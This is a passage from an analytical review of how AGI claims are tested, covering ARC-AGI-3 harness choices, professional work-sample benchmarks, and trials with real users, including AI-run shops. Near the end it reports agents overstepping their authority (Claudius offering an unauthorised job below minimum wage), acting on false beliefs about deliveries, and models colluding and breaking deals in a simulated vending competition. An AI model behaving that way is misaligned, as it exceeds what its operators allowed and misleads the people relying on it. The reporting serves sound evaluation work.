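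|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected even successful machines to need much more exploration than people. It now finds that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

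Astra's notes help to explain its performance. It invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of its planned moves, and it carried these notes from turn to turn.

The 96% covers only actions taken inside the games, while Chollet's formula also counts everything a system knew beforehand. Astra had been trained on far more text than any of the human players had read. The novelty of the games is meant to make that advantage irrelevant, but the foundation's account of the earlier puzzles shows how a developer could get around this by training on similar ones. Outsiders cannot inspect Astra's training data to rule this out. Astra was also less cost-efficient than the human players. Its two best runs cost about $340 and $475 per game, compared with less than $13 for a human attempt before bonuses.

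### What the harnesses do differently

OpenAI had described the difference five weeks earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the Semi-Private set. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains what happened during a game:

1. The model receives the grid as text, reasons privately, and then replies with an action and any notes it wants to keep.
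2. The foundation's harness keeps the reply but deletes the private reasoning. On the next turn the model can see its past moves and notes, but not the thinking that led to them, so it has to work out much of the game again.
3. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages. An early discovery then disappears unless the model copied it into later notes.
4. OpenAI's version keeps the private reasoning in the conversation.
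5. When the conversation grows too long, OpenAI's software replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model continues from there.

With these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as much text. The harness may therefore have partly caused some of the failures the foundation observed in the spring, such as not carrying a lesson from one level to the next.

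The foundation's Provider Adapter gives Astra the same two features. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the model was identical in both runs and that only how much of its own reasoning it could keep had changed. This may also explain why the table shows Astra doing better under the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, it may do its working in the notes, which the harness preserves.

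The title of TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, and on easier games, so Astra's 99.9% also required a better model. The article is right that the comparison widely shared after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, uses scores from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

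### Which score is the demonstrated capability?

One answer is 62.7%, because that score measures the model under the same conditions as its competitors. If every company brings its own software, the ranking partly measures how well that software is engineered. The foundation has seen a harness that researchers built around a few public games raise Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, using whatever notes it decides to keep.

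The other answer is 99.9%, because people will use the model with its memory switched on. OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that rival developers have no access to the adapter. TNW describes it as a set of documented features that any developer can call. That is true for anyone building on OpenAI's models, but a competitor would need an equivalent for its own. Chollet seems to accept the distinction. The technology site Noqta quotes him as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing general settings open to all users.

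For Principle 4, the second answer is better. A model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some suitable set of conditions, and 55 private games are a reasonable test of reliability within this format. The Standard harness is fair for comparing models with each other, but not with people, because it deletes the model's earlier reasoning. The human players had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so comparing the model with them under this harness is a poor way to measure how well it learns.

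Even so, the capability belongs to Astra with its memory features, and anyone who reports the score should mention them. OpenAI advises outside developers to stop using an older interface and to keep the model's reasoning, which suggests that some do neither. Those developers may get a system closer to the one that scored 62.7%, much as casual users of DALL-E 2 got worse pictures than skilled users did. Crediting the whole system also means that other systems can be credited with the capability. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, an earlier model from Anthropic, went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

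Choosing among settings after seeing the results can also inflate a score. According to Live Science, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, and the published post gave 99.9%. The foundation's table lists both scores, one for maximum and one for high reasoning, so OpenAI appears to have switched to the better run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under varying conditions until the result improves. This could add very little with the Provider Adapter, where all six settings score between 96.7% and 99.9%, but much more with the Standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

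### "AGI has arrived"

At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later pick Astra as the model that began it. But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in the launch materials. In a separate interview, though, Brockman said that for him personally "we're there". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

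Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI. On 6 September he posted that "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Nobody can check whether Astra met the threshold for AGI without a definition. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, asked Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, about this. She asked which humans OpenAI means when it describes AGI as generally smarter than humans, and smarter at what. On ARC-AGI-3, the verdict depends on which humans are the standard. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average human player scored 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so the average person would probably score lower on them. Astra's 62.7% is well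 below the foundation's baseline but probably above the average player's score, and someone who takes the average player as the standard has little reason to argue about harnesses. However, this comparison relies on OpenAI's own estimate for the public games, and an estimate for the private games would be better.

Marcus sets a much higher standard. In 2024, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks for a bet, and they would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. In comments reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus said that no AI system he knew of had succeeded at even one. Forrester, a consultancy, objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had already helped write the less demanding definition behind the ten-domain battery. It concludes that AGI has arrived at a barely competent level.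 Much of this disagreement would remain even if both sides accepted every published result.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one of many parts of general intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to new problems. He said he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, but he did not name an example. If he is right, such failures would count against Astra under a definition that requires every human ability, such as the foundation's own, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A definition that requires only "most" tasks would allow a few such failures.

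Marcus, who sets a higher standard, makes a similar objection. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he sees important progress in areas such as programming but no evidence that Astra has the required abilities in every area.

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal, published the fullest attempt to check Astra's breadth, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, on 10 September 2026. The paper compares the model with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to DeepMind's levels. They include an employment test, one in which a robot enrols as a student, and one in which a machine has to make coffee. The society found evidence on several dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. For the imitation game, it relied on results from earlier GPT models. It also warned against adding up the achievements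 of different systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

The society concludes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It lists uneven scores for Astra, including 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematical problems and 41.4% on a test of automating business workflows. Neither score is a percentile, so somebody would have to give the same tasks to skilled adults to place Astra on DeepMind's matrix.

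Results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis also suggest that Astra's large gain on unfamiliar games did not extend to all tasks. TNW and Live Science report that Astra scored 61 on the version of the firm's general index in use at launch, the same as Sol. Other models have since ranked higher. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had taken first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

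The ARC Prize Foundation praised Astra but declined to call it AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation points out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its position is consistent, although it is already planning harder benchmarks, for instance on open-ended innovation, which can look like moving the goalposts. Under its definition, a system must learn simple games as efficiently as people do to count as AGI, but that ability alone may not be enough.

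The foundation is asking for evidence from less artificial tasks, which is the concern of Principle 5, but this does not make deployment a condition for AGI. In its spring analysis, it argued that the games make the same demands as real work, where an AI agent will meet unfamiliar websites, forms and internal tools that nobody described in advance. The analogy is plausible, though a form on an unfamiliar website usually has labels, and a confused employee can ask a colleague. The foundation designed the games to be easy to see and hard to reason about, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. If so, part of Astra's gain may come from reading large grids of numbers better, which would help less with most office work.

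Chollet's 2019 paper contains a way to settle this. He wrote that a good benchmark should establish what it predicts by measuring how success on it relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. ARC-AGI-3 needs that comparison as much as the batteries of cognitive tests do.

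## Samples of professional work graded against people

Researchers can test whether success at puzzles or memory tests carries over to work by giving a system professional tasks. They collect the tasks with the files a professional would receive, have the system attempt them outside any live business, and ask experts to judge the results. Among existing tests, this design comes closest to satisfying DeepMind's Principles 4 and 5 together, because the tasks resemble work that people value and nobody has to deploy the system.

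In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed a forerunner of these tests. He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which, as Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes him, programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He would measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do. His wording requires only that programs be able to do the jobs, so a program could pass without replacing anybody. Unlike DeepMind, he included physical work. The jobs in his lecture slides include a housekeeping cleaner and a roofer's helper as well as a financial examiner and a computer programmer. Today's tests are narrower and use samples of work that people do on a computer.

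### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *GDPval*, for OpenAI. They chose the 44 mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and supplied a finished product for each task. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one example from Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and then prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet.

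On a subset of 220 tasks, graders from the same occupation compared each model's work with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine judgements per task for each model. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

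Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first GDPval results, with graders rating 47.6% of its products as good as the professional's or better. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models' work with that of other models, not with human work. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on a later edition of GDPval-AA. These ratings rank models but can't be converted into a success rate against professionals.

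### What a win rate says about a percentile

A system wins when the grader prefers its product to the person's, and ties when the grader rates them equal. A 50% win-or-tie rate is a different measure from the Competent level, which is the 50th percentile of skilled adults.

Ties raise the win-or-tie rate. If two equally good professionals tie on 20% of tasks, each wins 40% and has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Counting a tie as half a win corrects for this and lowers GPT-5.2 Pro's result from 74% to 67%.

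OpenAI's choice of opponents probably makes systems look weaker than a comparison with typical workers would. It recruited people with at least four years' experience and a history of recognition and promotion, who are likely to be better than the median member of their occupation. A system that beat them half the time could be well above that median.

A win rate would be an average over tasks even if the opponents were randomly chosen skilled adults. Like an average percentile, it can therefore disagree with a rule about *most* tasks. For example, a system that beats 55% of skilled adults on six out of ten tasks and 10% on the other four wins only 37% of its comparisons, even though it reaches the median on most tasks.

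Disagreement among graders also pulls results towards 50%. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time, the rate expected, ignoring ties, if each independently picked the better product about 82% of the time. Graders with that accuracy would prefer a model's work on 37% of tasks if it was actually better on 30%. To calculate a percentile for each task, OpenAI would need work from many professionals on that task and enough graders to rank it reliably.

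### A model that usually loses can still be useful

An employer may care less about the median than about whether using the model saves time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for an expert who tries the model once, checks its product, and does the task personally if the product isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the expert's checking time, w is the model's win rate, and H is the time the expert would need without the model. In the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The model worked 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the whole job only 1.12 times as fast.

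Setting the expected time equal to H gives a break-even win rate of (M + R)/H, or about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down. A model can therefore be useful in this arrangement while performing well below parity with an expert. The break-even rate depends on how long checking takes. If an expert could check a product in 20 minutes, a model that won 7% of the time would be worth trying. Nobody would call that model a competent professional, so evidence that a tool saves time does not show that it has reached DeepMind's threshold.

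### The Remote Labor Index

A second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 finished projects that people had already sold, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D animation, architecture, game development, audio production and data analysis. Each has a brief, input files and the freelancer's product. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9 because a few took more than 100.

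Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether each AI product satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate.

In the first results, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, which were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Evaluators judged 45.6% of all the AI work to be of poor quality and 35.7% to be incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes. The work that passed was mostly sound effects, logos, reports and simple data visualisations.

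Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 still led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in the July copy, which predates GPT-6 Astra.

Better elicitation accounts for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that the earliest runs had a limit of one hour and little suitable software. In the 2026 runs, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it was satisfied or the money ran out. The models improved as well, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with a similar harness, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. (Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text.)

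Grading is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate human graders gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and an AI judge that cannot use the professional software has the same weakness as the model it is grading.

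### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one test and 1.7% on the other

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 in 44 occupations | 240 in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Origin | Experts wrote them from experience | Finished projects |
| Usual products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Graders' question | Which product is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this one? |
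| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| Highest rate reported | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) | 15.8% (Fable 5, mid-2026) |

The difference in length is probably not the main explanation. Models did win less often on longer tasks in GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as human time rises. Current models still cannot do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

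Brand and Burnham point out that both tests supply all the necessary information in the request and its files, so missing context doesn't explain the gap either.

The pass standards differ more subtly than the scores suggest. GDPval is stricter in one respect, because a grader may prefer the professional's report for being slightly more helpful even when a client would have accepted the model's. But a preference lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a well-argued report can win despite an ugly chart. Client acceptance works more like a minimum, because a corrupt file or a missing scene can lead a client to reject an otherwise good project. Many of the freelance projects have several connected parts, which gives an agent more chances to fail this way.

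The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, where language models are strong, while the freelance projects mostly require visual or audio products. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct such work, for example by walking through a building they have modelled or playing a game they have written. The early agents also had to use substitutes for programs such as Photoshop that do not run on Linux. If the same graders applied the client-acceptance standard to GDPval products, researchers could see how much of the gap comes from the standard alone.

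These results show why a claim about "most" tasks is hard to assess without an agreed mix of tasks. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, though at different reasoning settings. It would succeed about 54% of the time on a list with three GDPval tasks for every freelance project from the Remote Labor Index, and about 37% of the time on an even mix. These estimates are rough because the two scores use different standards. Both tests cover several trades, so neither result describes a narrow system, but the score on a broad sample of office work was a poor predictor of the score on a broad sample of freelance work.

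### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Software allows a direct comparison between an automatic pass mark and a professional's judgement. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of programming problems from open-source projects, scored by running tests on the submitted code. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) that passed the tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had shown the maintainers code written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025.

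According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. LeadDev puts the rejection rate for code that passed the tests at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model. Many rejections were for failing to fix the underlying problem, not for style.

Maintainers also reject some human code, so METR used human-written contributions as a baseline, according to daily.dev's summary of the study. If maintainers accepted 80 of 100 good human contributions and 40 of 100 from a model, the model's adjusted rate would be 40/80, or 50%. Without this adjustment, the maintainers' inconsistency would lower the model's rate.

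The study measures the quality of first drafts, because the agents could not revise their code after criticism as a human contributor normally would. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on their capability. A test that allowed two rounds of comments would be a better basis for concluding that a system has not reached a level under DeepMind's rules.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that automated tests can also fail correct solutions, because programmers often write them to confirm one particular change. A benchmark can therefore both reject good code and accept bad code, and its total score shows neither problem.

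Research has no equivalent of a test suite, so people who know the question have to judge the results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge too harshly when somebody else answers their question. Still, the outcome resembles METR's in that the agents completed the technical steps but did not produce work an expert would accept.

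### Vague requests, colleagues and costly mistakes

A grader sees one request and one finished product, but much professional work happens before the request is clear. Patwardhan and colleagues partly tested how models handle unclear requests by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A human professional might also have struggled, or might have asked for the missing details, but the test did not allow questions. It therefore cannot show whether a system knows when to ask for help, as Principle 3 requires.

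Another benchmark, APEX-Agents, includes more of the clutter of real work. Its tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and the agent has to find what it needs among duplicate files and unrelated projects. Brand and Burnham give a top score of 30% for February 2026, but the clutter may not be the reason scores are low, because the tasks were also revised to make them harder for models. The newest models appear on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from professional workflows. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 42.6%. Both models also have a second score above 70%, which presumably gives credit for partly finished work.

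These tests involve little work with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with a client or a team. It also excludes work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search engines. An agent that did all 240 projects perfectly could still be bad at negotiating a deadline or noticing that a client had changed her mind.

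The tasks also stay the same while the world changes. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened. In a real job, the facts may change halfway through, and the worker has to notice and start again.

A win rate counts every loss equally. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked additional experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing products were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but about 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic failures made up no more than 2% of all its products.

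The calculation of time and cost savings excludes such mistakes. By this estimate, trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 of the $361 an expert would cost per task. That saving would disappear if one task in 100 led to a catastrophic mistake that the expert failed to catch, and these mistakes cost more than $5,400 on average. Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, so a fair comparison needs their rate.

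Rarer mistakes may not appear in a test of this size. If a system makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 tasks, a single run through 220 tasks has an 80% chance of containing none. A company that gave the system 10,000 such tasks a year could expect ten disastrous errors.

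## Trials with real users and real surroundings

Work samples leave out the client, who may describe the problem badly, ignore good advice or haggle over the price. Researchers can include such people by running a trial with patients, colleagues or customers. In several trials, systems have done much worse than earlier tests of the same skill suggested.

Some people take such a drop to mean that nobody had demonstrated the skill at the claimed level, because the earlier test left out a hard part of the task. Others conclude that the trial measured clumsy interfaces, inexperienced users or old habits, as when most people could not get DALL-E 2 to produce its best pictures. Someone who relies on Principle 4 will be drawn to the second interpretation, since a system's ability does not depend on how well people use it. To choose between the two, researchers have to find out which step caused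 the drop.

### Patients and chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do when they are ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person with symptoms and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions.

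The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. Separately, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions.

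| | Model alone (average) | Model in conversation (average) | People's final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | About 69% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right response | 56.3% | – | Under 44.2% |

The chatbots did not help. People in the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and the two groups chose the right response about equally often.

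The table shows that the success rate for naming conditions fell in two steps, by about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the person's answer.

Missing information caused much of the loss in the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 users left out important details in their opening message. Only seven of the 16 added symptoms later. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, but doctors know which questions to ask. A chatbot that doesn't ask them lacks a part of a doctor's skill that Principle 3 requires of any general system. Some errors were also clearly the model's. When two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

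Users and models share responsibility for the later loss more evenly. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Users were at fault when they ignored a model's clear recommendation of the right condition. But when a model mentioned the right condition among several wrong ones, it left the user to make the diagnosis they had come for help with.

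The result for choosing a response is less ambiguous. When given the whole scenario, the models still chose wrongly in more than four out of ten cases, so they would have been unreliable advisers even to users who made no mistakes.

The study's design could also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, no matter how many wrong ones it also included, so a model working alone that listed many conditions would have scored better than a person who listed one. Participants were also paid £2.25 to read about an imaginary illness, whereas a frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully, or less clearly.

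Bean and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a cheaper substitute for human participants, having it play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Even expert users may gain little from a model. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, doctors with access to a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

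The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that developers have since replaced several times, so the percentages don't show how current chatbots perform. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit or the gap will widen.

### Programmers and coding assistants

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that METR ran with expert users in early 2025. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. After they defined each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools, such as the code editor Cursor Pro, to complete it.

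The programmers, who had an average of five years' experience with the code, took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, they still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

This result is weak evidence about the level of the AI system. The trial measured how long an expert took with the system available, including time spent writing requests and checking answers. Somebody who has worked on a project for five years is far better at changing it than the median programmer, so a tool could slow that person down and still match the median programmer. The trial is better evidence against relying on testimonials. If experienced users can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time, their enthusiasm does not demonstrate what it can do.

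METR (2026) then reported on a larger experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group.

| Programmers | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial (16) | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning (10) | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New (47) | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

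Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR does not trust the estimates. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, and one participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

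An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if participants withhold the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half. The overall saving is 35%, but if the programmer submits only tasks from the first half, the experiment measures 10%.

METR therefore thinks that its new figures probably understate the benefit, and that programmers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a re-analysis by an outsider, estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. Assumptions that deliberately favour AI raise this to about 20%. The problem also affected the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting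 tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

METR has looked for other ways to measure the effect, including a May 2026 survey about the speed and value of people's work with AI. METR (2026) regards surveys as flawed but useful, and warns that people find it hard to answer complex questions about quantities accurately, a concern the original trial supports.

The move from a measured slowdown to a probable speed-up suggests that the 2025 figure depended heavily on the tools and working habits of the time. It doesn't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from practice, because both changed between the experiments.

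### A simulated shop and real ones

A shop allows a more direct comparison, since researchers can give an AI agent nearly the same job in a simulation and in a real shop. Backlund and Petersson, who run the AI testing company Andon Labs, simulated a vending machine business in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It researches products, emails suppliers, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that stands in for the person who stocks the machine. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A formula sets how many items customers buy, based on price, variety, weather and the day of the week. The main score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

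Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. The human baseline was $844, but it came from one person who played for five hours, so it can't be used to assign the model a percentile. The model was also erratic. In its shortest run, it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to stock the machine, and declared the business closed. It then tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

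In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment, and staff called the model Claudius. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Employees persuaded it to give many discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees and qualified for the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

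The simulation could not have revealed that weakness, because its customers responded to prices and never argued. The simulated patients were also easier to deal with than real people. In both cases the researchers had left out or oversimplified the part of the job that involves other people.

Anthropic blamed many of the failures on poor instructions and missing tools. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how it tested that explanation in the next phase, using two newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and compare suppliers in a web browser. It also had instructions to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in three cities. This supports the view that the earlier loss was partly due to poor instructions and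 missing tools, but how much is uncertain because Anthropic changed the models at the same time.

Some problems remained after the improvements. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which is illegal under a 1958 American law that few human shopkeepers would know about. But Claudius also offered a member of staff a job as a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage. It accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how his colleagues had voted, and declared another employee the real chief executive. The AI manager did little to prevent such mistakes. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

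Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* then tried to break a similar kiosk in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. Few customers set out to ruin a shop, but ordinary shop assistants know not to give away the stock just because somebody keeps asking, so this failure is hard to blame on the interface.

Andon Labs has since made the simulation harsher with Vending-Bench 2, in which suppliers may cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds over a full simulated year. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could end the year with about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) covers a version with competing machines, in which Claude Opus 5 did best with an average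 of $11,182. Competition probably lowered that figure, so it is not directly comparable with the human estimate. *AutoVend* (2026) lists five other simulated shops, most from 2026, ranging from online stores to a supermarket.

Andon Labs also opened two businesses to the public in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for one of them, Andon Market in San Francisco, and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent running on a Claude model. Luna manages two human employees. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. According to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*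 (2026), a visitor in September found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast.

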